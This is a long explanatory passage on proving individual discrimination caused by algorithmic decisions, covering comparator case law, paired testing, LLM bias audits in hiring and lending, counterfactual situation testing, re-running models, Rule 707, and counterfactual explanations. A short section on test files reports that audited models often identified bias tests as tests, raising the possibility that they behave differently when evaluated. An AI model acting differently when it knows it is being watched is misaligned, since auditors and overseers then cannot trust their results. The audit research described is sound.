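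Jacqueline Lewis, a Black police detective in Union City, Georgia, lost her job and named two white male officers as comparators. In 2019 the full Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled against her, holding that comparators must be "similarly situated in all material respects". The court dropped its earlier tests, "same or similar" and "nearly identical", and rejected a looser test from the federal appeals court in Chicago that excludes a comparison only if it is useless. Lewis's comparators failed because the city had dealt with them under different policies, for different medical conditions and at different times. The court also required the comparison at the first of the three steps, so a claimant who relies on a poor comparator can lose before the employer has to explain anything.

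According to Buchanan's *Eleventh Circuit Clarifies "Similarly Situated" Standard for Discrimination*, a good comparator usually behaved in the same way as the claimant, was subject to the same policy and supervisor, and has a similar work record. Software makes part of this easier to prove. If one model scored both applicants for the same job against the same threshold, the employer cannot say that different managers judged them. It can still point to differences between their files, since the files of two real people always differ. But in *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024), Alvarez and Ruggieri note that discrimination law also allows a hypothetical comparator, which a statistical method can construct.

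### Why one pair proves little

Suppose an unbiased employer calls back one applicant in four at random. If a white and a Black applicant with identical qualifications apply, there is a 19 per cent chance that the employer calls only the white one and the same chance that it calls only the Black one. A single split pair, in which only one applicant is called, is therefore very weak evidence of bias. But if nine out of ten split pairs favour the white applicant, luck is a poor explanation, because an unbiased employer would favour the white applicant in nine or more of them only about 1 per cent of the time.

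Paired testing creates such pairs deliberately. An organisation gives two testers the same invented income, job and family, and sends both to the same landlord or employer. The testers differ only in a protected characteristic.

According to the plaintiffs' complaint, Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, asked Havens Realty about apartments near Richmond, Virginia, four times in March and July 1978. Each time, the company told her it had none but told a white tester it had vacancies. These pairs are better evidence than four pairs of job applications in which only one applicant succeeded, because whether an apartment is vacant is a fact rather than a judgment about the applicant.

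In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Coleman, a tester, could sue over a lie about available housing, even though she never meant to rent and may have expected the lie. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing, so the lie itself was the injury, and Coleman did not have to prove that she had lost a home. R. Kent Willis, a white tester, was told the truth and could not sue as a tester. A separate part of the Act, on refusals to rent, does require a genuine offer. Coleman's claim as a tester still failed because she sued more than 180 days after her last visit.

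The Court also let the testers' employer, a fair-housing organisation, sue over the money and time it had spent countering the discrimination. A 2024 Supreme Court decision on when organisations may sue has since narrowed that route. In *Fair Hous. Ctr. of Metro. Detroit v. Am. House Grosse Pointe*, the Sixth Circuit then sent a testing group's case back for more evidence of its injury. In February 2026 an appeals panel denied standing to a fair-housing organisation that had sued over CoreLogic's tenant-screening algorithm (Whitford 2026, *US group-standing concept takes fresh blow in CoreLogic tenant algorithm appeal*). Individuals have fared better. In 2025 a federal judge in the Western District of Tennessee held that the new limits did not apply to a man suing under the Fair Housing Act on his own behalf.

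*Havens* may not help someone who tests tenant-screening software. A low score is not a false statement about whether an apartment is available, so the tester would need another legal basis. She might also get no score, because a model that looks up credit records will find none for an invented tenant.

### The same file under two names

Correspondence tests use written applications instead of people. In the best-known one, which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004, résumés with distinctively white names received 50 per cent more callbacks than similar résumés with distinctively Black names. Researchers now run the same kind of test on large language models, which are general-purpose systems that read and write text. These audits cost little enough to repeat tens of thousands of times, and claimants can run them even if they cannot get a vendor's own bias tests, as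 Workday's opponents could not.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models act as a hiring manager who answers yes or no to each candidate. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles for real American job postings. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes to candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, which date from 2024 to April 2026, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear gap.

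The counts for GPT-3.5-turbo show how little a gap of this size proves about one applicant. The model passed only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. A white name would have turned a rejection into a pass for only four of every 100 Black-named candidates. The name was a but-for cause of those four rejections.

Even for those four, race may not have been the reason. The 443 pairs that went the other way suggest that the model also reacted to particular names in ways unrelated to race. If those reactions affected equal numbers of pairs in each direction, race explains about 510 of the 953 rejections, or 54 per cent. A claimant with one such pair would only just meet the civil standard of proof.

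Lending audits have found larger gaps. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) turned 1,000 real mortgage applications into 6,000 by combining each with two races and three credit scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often when the file described the applicant as Black, and suggested interest rates about 0.35 percentage points higher. The researchers found similar patterns in eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and also when names or cities, rather than an explicit label, hinted at race. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell by 60 per cent.

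In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues tested four small open models on 8,373 applications that lenders had denied, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They left out race and made a second version of each application with neighbourhood figures from a mostly white area of the same city. The paired areas had similar incomes relative to the city's. Three models refused the original version significantly more often, and Mistral-7B showed almost no gap. The largest difference was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 per cent of the originals and 34.0 per cent of the altered versions.

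That gap is more than twice as wide as the one Bowen and colleagues found, but it would help a single applicant less. By the lower limit used for drug studies, the neighbourhood accounts for at least 38 per cent of the refusals in New York. Refusals were much rarer in the experiments with race labels, where the models approved 87 to 95 per cent of applications. On those figures, the label accounts for at least about half of GPT-4 Turbo's refusals of Black applicants.

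More recent models do better, at least on simple tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two with downloadable weights, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and the applications differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups showed a statistically significant gap after the usual correction for running many tests. Being first on the list moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted disparities of known size. Their method reliably found the larger ones but not the smallest, so it could have missed a small bias.

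### Test files and real files

A model may behave differently in these audits if it recognizes that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one profile under four names, and when asked what the request was for, the models usually identified it as a test of bias. When the researchers hid the comparison by including candidates of different quality, the models hardly ever mentioned bias and still showed no clear preference.

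Simple tests can also miss gaps between groups, which is a bigger problem. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models that looked fair on plain prompts, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they added a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points appeared, in favour of Black and female candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and 12 invented profiles for each field, so their result does not rule out similar gaps in an employer's real system.

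The answer also depends on what the researchers vary and what they ask. Tonneau and colleagues, whose study is described in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed a model's answers in only partly overlapping ways. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Estimates for the male versions averaged between 1 and 2.8 per cent higher, although most of the later models in the audit by Gao and colleagues favoured women for interviews. Part of the salary gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. For a single résumé, either version could receive the higher estimate.

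All of these audits tested general-purpose models with prompts that researchers had written. They are good evidence of how a model tends to behave on such inputs. To use one in court, a claimant would have to show that the employer's product ran on the same version of the model, with similar instructions, and that her file resembled the test files.

### Searching the records for neighbours

A claimant who can get the records of past decisions does not need invented applicants. Europeans often call paired testing situation testing, and Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, describe an automated form that Thanh and colleagues introduced in 2011. It looks for many comparators among people who really applied:

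1. Measure how far each applicant is from the claimant. For a number such as salary, divide the difference by the range among all applicants. For a category, count 0 if the two match and 1 if they do not. Average these distances, leaving out the protected characteristic.
2. Choose the k nearest people from the claimant's own group and the k nearest from the comparison group. Human situation tests often use 30.
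3. Work out the share of each set that was refused, p1 for the claimant's group and p2 for the other, and subtract.
4. Check whether the gap could be luck, by calculating the lowest value it plausibly has:

(p1 − p2) − 1.645 × √((p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / k)

If the result is above zero, the gap is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

Suppose a bank uses the rule from Alvarez and Ruggieri's simulation and approves a loan when the applicant's salary plus five times the account balance exceeds $225,000. A woman with a salary of $90,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches $215,000, so the bank refuses her. Suppose it also refused 12 of the 15 women most similar to her and 10 of the 15 most similar men. The refusal rate is 13 percentage points higher for the women, but the lowest plausible value of that gap is minus 13 points, so the test does not detect discrimination.

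### Adjusting the claimant first

That result is unsurprising, because the bank's rule ignores sex. But it is arguable whether a man with the same salary and savings is in the same position. *Mutatis Mutandis* illustrates the question with Clara, a researcher and mother whose university denied her tenure because she had published only 12 papers. Mike also published 12 and did not get tenure, so she has no claim if he is the comparator. Vincent published 18 and got tenure. If motherhood reduced Clara's output by about six papers, Vincent may be the fairer comparator.

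Counterfactual situation testing includes this adjustment. It needs a causal model, a set of equations for how the protected characteristic affects everything else in the file. In the simulation, being a woman lowers salary by $15,000 on average and savings by about $5,700, partly because a lower salary leaves less to save. Adding those amounts back gives the claimant a salary of $105,000 and a balance of $30,700, which come to $258,500 under the bank's rule. The method keeps the 15 women nearest to her real profile but compares them with the 15 men nearest to the adjusted one. If the bank refused none of those men, the gap is 80 percentage points and its lowest plausible value is 63.

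Alvarez and Ruggieri ran both methods on 5,000 simulated applicants, of whom 1,712 were women:

| People in each set (k) | Women flagged, unadjusted | Women flagged, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55 | 288 |
| 50 | 84 | 342 |
| 250 | 204 | 534 |

Adjustment made less difference in some tests on real data. The researchers applied their own admissions rule to the records of 21,790 American law school applicants. Using 15 neighbours, the test for sex flagged 77 applicants without adjustment and 78 with it, while the test for race flagged 33 non-white applicants without adjustment and 256 with it.

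A higher count does not mean more valid claims. The adjusted method is only as reliable as its causal model, and the researchers acknowledge that no model is certain to be the right one. A court would have to decide how much being a woman had lowered this claimant's salary, which may be harder than the original question, and whether the bank should be held responsible for that reduction. In an American disparate treatment case the bank normally would not be, so the comparator would be someone like Mike. Alvarez and Ruggieri designed their method for indirect discrimination under EU law.

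In both versions, the parties can dispute the measure of similarity. The formula gives every attribute equal weight, so a trivial one counts as much as salary, and one very rich applicant can stretch the salary range so far that everyone else's salaries look alike. Employers can add fields that separate the claimant from her comparators, and claimants can argue for leaving them out. Neither side can match on anything missing from the records, such as how well an applicant interviewed.

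The number of neighbours matters too. If a bank refused four of the five nearest women and two of the five nearest men, the gap in refusal rates is 40 points, but its lowest plausible value is about minus 7. If it refused 12 of the 15 nearest women and six of the 15 nearest men, the gap is still 40 points, but its lowest plausible value is 13. Using more neighbours gives a steadier result but brings in people less like the claimant, until the test only measures the gap between the two groups as a whole.

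This affects claimants from small groups most. An employer may have no other applicant like D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman. Testing her deafness and her ancestry separately would give larger groups, but could miss discrimination against people who have both traits. In the law school data, with 15 neighbours, the adjusted method flagged eight non-white women when the researchers required both a gap for race and a gap for sex, and 130 when they tested the combination directly.

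Both versions show how the decision maker treated people near the claimant, and her own case may be an exception. Alvarez and Ruggieri also ran a version that adds the claimant and her adjusted profile to the two sets. With 15 neighbours, it flagged 420 women. For 376 of them, the bank's rule refused the real profile and approved the adjusted one. For the other 44, both profiles got the same decision, so sex was not a but-for cause of the outcome even though it made a difference to their neighbours. Only running the model on each woman's own file could distinguish the two groups.

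## Re-running the model on one person's file

Unlike Ann's headache, an application can sometimes go through the same process again with one thing changed, if somebody kept the file and the version of the model that scored it. This re-run lets a court see what would have happened with that change, at least for the step that the software carried out.

In the example of the 1,000 applicants from a protected group, the model rejected 800, of whom 100 would have passed if it had not marked the group down. Based on group figures alone, each rejected applicant had a one in eight chance of being among the 100, so none could meet the civil standard. Suppose an expert finds that the model takes 8 points off the score of everyone in the group and that the threshold is 60. Without the deduction, an applicant who scored 55 would have scored 63 and passed, while one who scored 40 would have scored 48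 and still failed. The 100 are the people who scored at least 52 but less than 60, and the expert can list them by name.

The employer benefits as well, because it can now defeat the other 700 claims on the facts.

A careful expert first runs the file unchanged. If the model gives the original result of 55 again, the expert probably has the right version, settings and data. A different result, such as 58, means something has changed since the decision, so the results of any altered run are doubtful too.

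The figure of 100 also assumes that the threshold stays at 60, but many employers instead take a fixed number of people. In the same example, the model passed 300 of 1,000 applicants from outside the group, so 500 passed in all. If the employer had room for only 500 and the groups are otherwise alike, removing the deduction would raise the threshold above 60 and give each group about 250 places. Only about 50 more members of the protected group would then pass, and the applicant with 63 might not be among them. Restoring her 8 points while leaving everyone else's score alone would overstate her case, so the expert has to re-run all 2,000 files.

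### Inputs that stand in for the characteristic

Designers usually leave sex and race out of their models, so an expert has no such field to change. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, give the example of a store manager who sets a minimum height for staff because the shelves are high. Suppose a program applies this rule and rejects a woman who is 160 centimetres tall. Even if her file lists her sex, changing it to male won't change the result, because her height stays the same. The employer could present that as proof that her sex didn't matter. But if the expert removes the height rule instead, she passes.

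A model trained on past data can penalize a protected characteristic through many inputs at once. It might take off 5 points for a gap in employment and 3 for part-time work, both more common among women. A woman with both loses 8 points even though the model never receives her sex. Derek Mobley's degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, is another such input. An expert therefore has to work out which inputs reveal something about the characteristic, and there may be hundreds, each only loosely related to it.

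British law treats some of these substitutes as the characteristic itself. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that a claim of direct discrimination can rest on an exact proxy, a criterion that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic. Courts have accepted pregnancy as an exact proxy for being female, and a state retirement age that differed between men and women as an exact proxy for sex. An employer whose model uses such a proxy therefore cannot escape liability just by deleting the sex field, and it lacks the general defence of justification available in cases of indirect discrimination. A gap in employment is not an exact proxy, because men have gaps too, so a woman complaining about it would normally have to bring an indirect claim.

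The type of claim also determines what the expert should change. Under the British decisions that Sargeant and Magnusson discuss, a direct claim needs a causal link between the characteristic and the treatment, so the expert changes the characteristic and any exact proxy for it. An indirect claim needs a link between the employer's practice and the disadvantage that both the group and the claimant suffered, so the expert removes the practice.

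Removing every input that correlates with a characteristic would go too far. Sargeant and Magnusson ask whether an input would still help a modeller who knew the true process behind the outcome. Hair length correlates with sex but has no plausible effect on whether someone repays a loan, so it should be removed. A postcode may correlate with race, but it also helps an insurer estimate flood risk. It should be of no use to a university judging an applicant's merit.

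### Choosing what to compare with

Even an expert who knows how the model works must choose among several ways to define the alternative. The simplest is to change the one input and leave the rest of the file unchanged.

A second approach changes everything that the characteristic influenced as well. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a decision as fair to an individual if it would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. Write A for the characteristic, X for the rest of the file, U for the background facts about the person that the characteristic does not affect, and Ŷ for the model's output. The model is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every alternative value a′:

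P(Ŷ with A set to a, given U = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′, given U = y | X = x, A = a)

In both terms, "given U" means the person's background facts stay the same. To calculate the right-hand side, an expert uses the actual file and a causal model to estimate U, sets the characteristic to a′, recalculates everything in the file that depends on it, and runs the adjusted file directly through the statistical model. Alvarez and Ruggieri adjusted a claimant's file in a similar way, but used the adjusted file to look for comparators.

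The third approach keeps the claimant's file as it is and replaces the model with a lawful one.

Suppose an employer's model gives 4 points for each year of unbroken experience, adds the applicant's mark in a test out of 50, and subtracts 3 points if she is a woman. The threshold is 60. An expert estimates that being a woman shortens unbroken experience by two years on average. A court also finds that the employer cannot justify giving experience so much weight, and that a lawful model would give 2 points a year and 1.5 points for each test mark, with the same threshold. The model rejected all three of these women:

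| | Years | Test mark | Actual score | Sex changed | Sex and experience changed | Lawful model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 22 | 59 | 62 | 70 | 53 |
| Maya | 6 | 30 | 51 | 54 | 62 | 57 |
| Ines | 3 | 38 | 47 | 50 | 58 | 63 |

Ruth passes if the expert changes her sex, whether or not the expert also changes her experience, but fails under the lawful model, which gives less weight to her long career. Maya passes only if the expert changes both her sex and her experience. Ines passes only under the lawful model.

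In an American disparate treatment case, the wrong is the 3-point deduction, so Ruth can show that she lost the place because of it. In a disparate impact case about the weight given to experience, Ines can show that she lost the place because of that weight. If Ruth brought only the disparate impact claim, she would lose on causation, even though the employer marked her down for being a woman.

Maya's case depends on whether the employer is legally responsible for the effect of her sex on her career, and on the estimate of that effect. If she had lost one year of experience because of her sex instead of two, her adjusted score would be 58 and she would fail. The two years are an average, and Maya may have lost four years or none.

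Some researchers take a middle course and count the characteristic's influence only along certain causal paths. In the method described in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022), the expert changes the characteristic along the chosen paths and keeps the other paths as they would have been without the change. For instance, a court might decide that the employer should answer for a year Maya lost because it had once refused her full-time work, but not for a year she lost elsewhere. That again gives her 58. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) points out that path-specific methods assume the causal graph, the diagram of which facts influence which.

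Binkyte and colleagues also propose asking whether the outcome would have been different without the algorithm. Their measure compares the effect of a protected characteristic on past human decisions with its effect on the model's. If being a woman lowered the chance of an interview by 10 percentage points when recruiters decided and lowers it by 6 when the model does, the model has reduced the disparity by 4 points. They tested the measure on simulated data.

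That can help a court decide whether an employer should have adopted the software. It cannot show whether last year's recruiters would have picked Ines, because nobody can re-run their decisions. Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that civil rights law is better suited to algorithms than to people, mainly because an algorithm can be run again with altered inputs, while a manager's thinking cannot be isolated and repeated.

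### Can anyone switch a person's race?

The simplest kind of re-run resembles a federal appeals court's test in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, which was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". The computer scientist Judea Pearl quotes this test to support his causal account of discrimination, although legal scholars do not regard *Carson* as an important decision.

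Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this way of detecting discrimination is wrong. On her account, race consists of social practices, institutions and expectations, so it is not a separate trait that an experimenter could change while holding schooling, income and neighbourhood fixed. She calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, meaning that the word both describes an act and condemns it. To apply it, a court needs an account of what the racial categories are and a moral theory of what is fair, and measuring a causal effect cannot provide either.

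Lily Hu argues in *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019) that if the wrong found in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study of names on résumés were simply that employers reacted to an irrelevant feature, an experiment comparing Katie with Claire would be just as interesting. Researchers compare Greg with Jamal because of the history the names carry, and they try to hold that history constant in the experiment.

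If an expert re-ran the model on Derek Mobley's file with the word "white" added and the Morehouse degree left in, the re-run would test only the effect of that label. The expert could also replace Morehouse, but no college is the correct substitute. A white man with Mobley's abilities might have gone to a state university or to Yale, and the model would score each differently.

Hu argues in Phenomenal World (2019) that path-specific methods do not answer Kohler-Hausmann, even though they include the effects of race on schooling and work. They still change race at the top of a diagram and trace the effects down, and the analyst then decides which paths are fair. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reviews philosophy and social science and similarly concludes that social categories often do not permit a suitable hypothetical change. A statement about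 what would have happened to a person had they been of another race may then be neither true nor false.

The most common reply is that an experiment can change the race a decision maker perceives without changing the applicant's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in causal inference research, and say that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. They warn that if the two are the same, such studies could establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court. Other researchers treat race as a bundle of components, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, and study the effect of changing each one.

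The reply about perception is stronger for software than for people. A recruiter may notice things that nobody wrote down, but a model receives only its inputs, and an expert can change any of them exactly. If adding "white" to a file raises its score by 8 points and turns a rejection into a pass, that input changed the result, however race is defined. Kohler-Hausmann's objection is much stronger against a negative result. An employer that changes one field and gets the same rejection has shown only that the field played no part, which doesn't rule out a role for race.

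Many claims also avoid the problem. D.K.'s expert would only need to replace the software's transcript of her answers with an accurate one and score it again, without imagining D.K. as a hearing applicant. If an applicant's file contained a stranger's conviction, the expert would only need to remove it and score the file again.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The lawful model in the table was a single formula, but an employer trying to build a lawful model could have ended up with any of many equally accurate ones, a phenomenon called model multiplicity. The result depends on which past records developers train on, which of two overlapping inputs they keep, and often on the random numbers that training starts from.

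Two equally accurate models can disagree about many applicants, so equal accuracy does not settle what would have happened to one applicant. Suppose each model makes the wrong yes-or-no decision about 20 of every 100 applicants. They disagree about an applicant only when one is right and the other wrong. If they are wrong about the same 20 people, they never disagree. If they are wrong about different people, they disagree about 40, and if their mistakes are independent, they disagree about 32. In general, two models with an error rate of e can disagree about any share of applicants from zero to 2e. An applicant far above the threshold will usually pass under all such models, while one close to it may not.

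Multiplicity matters when the wrong lies in the training, for example because the developers used past managers' prejudiced hiring decisions. Removing that wrong means training another model, and each retrained model may give the claimant a different result. Multiplicity hardly matters when the expert can correct the wrong without retraining the model, as with the 8-point deduction or D.K.'s transcript.

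"Ines would have been accepted" could then mean that at least one lawful model accepts her. That is too easy to prove, since anyone near the threshold can probably find such a model, and the employer can just as easily find one that rejects her. It is more useful to estimate what the employer would probably have done. An expert could train 200 lawful models on the data the employer had at the time, using the same kind of software. If 150 accept Ines, the probability that she would have passed is 75 per cent, and she meets the civil standard.

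That percentage depends on which models the expert includes. An expert for the employer might train 200 other models that give experience more weight and find that only 80 of them accept her. The court would have to decide which set better represents what the employer would have built, using evidence such as its earlier models, its budget and its instructions to developers.

Sargeant and Magnusson argue that modellers are legally responsible for a model's estimation error for a person, which is the estimated probability of an outcome, such as default on a loan, minus the true probability. If a woman's true risk of default is 8 per cent and the model estimates 12, they hold the modeller responsible for the 4-point error but treat the 8 per cent as a general risk that no model could remove. They do not expect courts to make modellers liable for every error. They are concerned with errors that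 differ by protected characteristic among people with the same legitimate features, such as when a model overestimates the risk of women with a given income and savings but is accurate for men with the same income and savings.

A claimant cannot directly measure the model's error in her own case, because nobody observes her true risk of 8 per cent. Disagreement among equally accurate models is a partial warning, since they cannot all be right about her risk, but models that agree may still share a mistake that came from the same biased records.

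### Models that do not repeat themselves

The models discussed so far always produce the same score when run again on the same file. A language model may reject an application and accept an identical one the next day, because it writes by calculating a probability for each possible next fragment of text and usually picking one at random according to those probabilities. If one early word differs, the model can reach a different conclusion.

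Operators can turn off the random draw so the model always takes the most likely fragment of text. The output may still vary, because computers round their calculations slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they process at the same time. When two fragments are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. The company that supplies the model may also update or withdraw it before a case reaches trial.

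Kim and Eisler accept that individual outputs of language models vary, but say that patterns across a population are stable enough to test. They cite a 2025 experiment by Jiafu An and colleagues in which prominent language models evaluated about 361,000 résumés over 500 iterations and produced consistent racial and gender disparities. That supports their argument about disparate impact, which concerns groups. Stable averages help a single applicant less, because a model could reject 70 per cent of a group in every run without rejecting the same people each time.

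Re-running the model can still provide evidence about D.K. Suppose an expert runs the software's transcript of her answers through a language model 100 times, and the model rejects her 70 times. With an accurate transcript, it rejects her 20 times in 100. The formula for the probability of causation applies to these two rates, with runs of one file in place of patients. Given that the model did reject her, the probability that the bad transcript was a but-for cause is at least (70 − 20) / 70, or 71 per cent, and at most 100 per cent.

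This is much better evidence than a population study with the same figures. Every run uses her own application, so there is no doubt about whether she resembles the people studied. But we still don't know whether the accurate transcript would have prevented the original rejection.

A single re-run would prove very little. If the model accepts D.K. with the accurate transcript, the employer can answer that it also accepts her three times in ten with the bad one. Ten runs of each version would still leave margins of error of about 25 points or more on each rejection rate. With 100 runs of each, the margins are about 9 points on the 70 per cent rate with the bad transcript and 8 on the 20 per cent rate with the accurate one. Even if both rates are off by that much in the employer's favour, the minimum probability that the bad transcript caused her rejection is 54 per cent, just enough for D.K.

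Paired audits of language models have the same problem unless researchers send each version through several times, which costs more.

### The recruiter who decides afterwards

A re-run can show only how the software's output would have changed. In the first example, it shows that the applicant with 55 points would have scored 63, but a recruiter may have made the final decision about whom to interview. The expert cannot re-run the recruiter's decision, so this part of the case again depends on statistics and testimony.

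Suppose recruiters interviewed 70 of every 100 applicants who scored about 63, and 10 of every 100 who scored about 55. Then 30 per cent missed an interview at the higher score and 90 per cent at the lower one. If the score explains that difference, the probability that the deduction caused her to miss the interview is at least (90 − 30) / 90, or 67 per cent.

If the recruiters instead interviewed 40 per cent at both scores, the minimum is zero. They may have ignored the scores, in which case the model's discrimination probably did her no harm. Testimony and system logs could show whether recruiters opened the scores. The comparison could mislead if recruiters preferred the people with 63 points because of their references or experience and would have chosen them without the software.

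Her chance of a job offer is lower than her chance of an interview. If one interview in four leads to an offer, and nothing distinguishes her from the other candidates, a 67 per cent chance of an interview gives her about a 17 per cent chance of an offer.

### Getting a re-run into evidence

In an American federal court, expert testimony about a re-run must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and reflects reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The rule's text has stated the "more likely than not" standard since 2023.

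For a re-run, sufficient data would mean the claimant's actual file and the model that scored it, or convincing evidence that a substitute behaves the same way. The obvious check on the method is whether it reproduces the original score. The last requirement again involves the choice of counterfactual. If the case concerns only the 3-point deduction and an expert adjusts Maya's experience, the expert has answered a question the jury does not have to decide, and a judge could exclude the result for that reason.

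Judge Jesse Furman, writing as chair of the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, says in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who relies on AI. It is less clear what applies when a witness with no expertise runs a model and tells the court the result. For example, a human-resources manager might testify that she re-ran the claimant's file with the sex changed to male and got the same rejection, or a claimant might testify that a chatbot rated her résumé higher under a white name.

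The committee proposed Rule 707 to close that gap and published it for comment in August 2025. According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if that rule would apply to the same evidence from a human witness. The draft would exempt basic scientific instruments.

Some lawyers commented that there was no problem to solve yet, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said that courts were already seeing such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She also answered critics who feared the rule would make it easier to introduce AI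 evidence without an expert, writing that "the status quo already allows this".

At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee discussed a revised draft that refers to artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. The draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Under the accompanying note, judges are to consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether the output "can be reproduced or audited". The committee decided to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting before sending the draft out for another round of comments.

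Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was necessary (LCJ, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*). Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, wrote in an abstract that the proposal "did not survive its public comment period" (quoted in Solum, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's wider effort on AI rules.

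Bellin would extend the rule against hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what somebody else told them, to statements by AI. Some AI output would still be admissible under the rule's exceptions. Furman's report disagreed, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and no lawyer can cross-examine software.

The stalled rule matters less to claimants than it might seem, because a serious re-run usually needs an expert, and Rule 702 already applies to experts. Under both rules, what must be reliable depends on what the party is trying to prove. When a party offers a program's output as true, such as a facial recognition match, the court needs to know whether the program is accurate. A claimant who re-runs a hiring model is usually trying to prove that the model treated her badly, and its inaccuracy may be what she is complaining about.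 She needs to show that the reproduction is reliable, meaning that the model in the expert's laboratory behaves as the employer's did on the day of the decision.

If a party offers a re-run through a witness who is not an expert, the judge can still apply older rules. Under Rule 901, for example, the judge considers whether a process "produces an accurate result", but according to Furman's report, the threshold is significantly lower than the one for expert testimony.

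## Explanations of a single decision

Most people who get a bad decision have neither the file nor the model needed to re-run it. Usually the most they can expect is the organisation's reasons for the decision, which several laws now require it to give. Those reasons can be accurate and still omit the fact a lawsuit would depend on.

### The smallest change that reverses the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by stating what would have had to differ in a person's data for the model to decide otherwise. Such a counterfactual explanation doesn't require anyone to describe how the model works. In their example, a lender tells a customer that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000.

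Many changes could reverse a refusal, so a program searches for one that alters the person's data as little as possible. Write x for the data, x′ for an altered version, f(x′) for the score the model gives that version, and y′ for the score the person needs. The program looks for the x′ that makes this sum smallest:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is large when the altered file scores far from the target. The second part, d, measures how much the file has changed. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the program raises it until the altered file scores close enough to the target.

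Measuring the change requires a common scale for dollars and years. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is how far a typical applicant is from the median applicant, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose an American lender gives 2 points for every $1,000 of income and 3 points for every year in the current job. It subtracts 1 point for every $1,000 of debt and 10 points if the applicant is unmarried, although American law forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status. The passing score is 100. Nora is unmarried, earns $48,000, has been in her job for four years and owes $6,000. She scores 96 + 12 − 6 − 10 = 92, and the lender refuses her.

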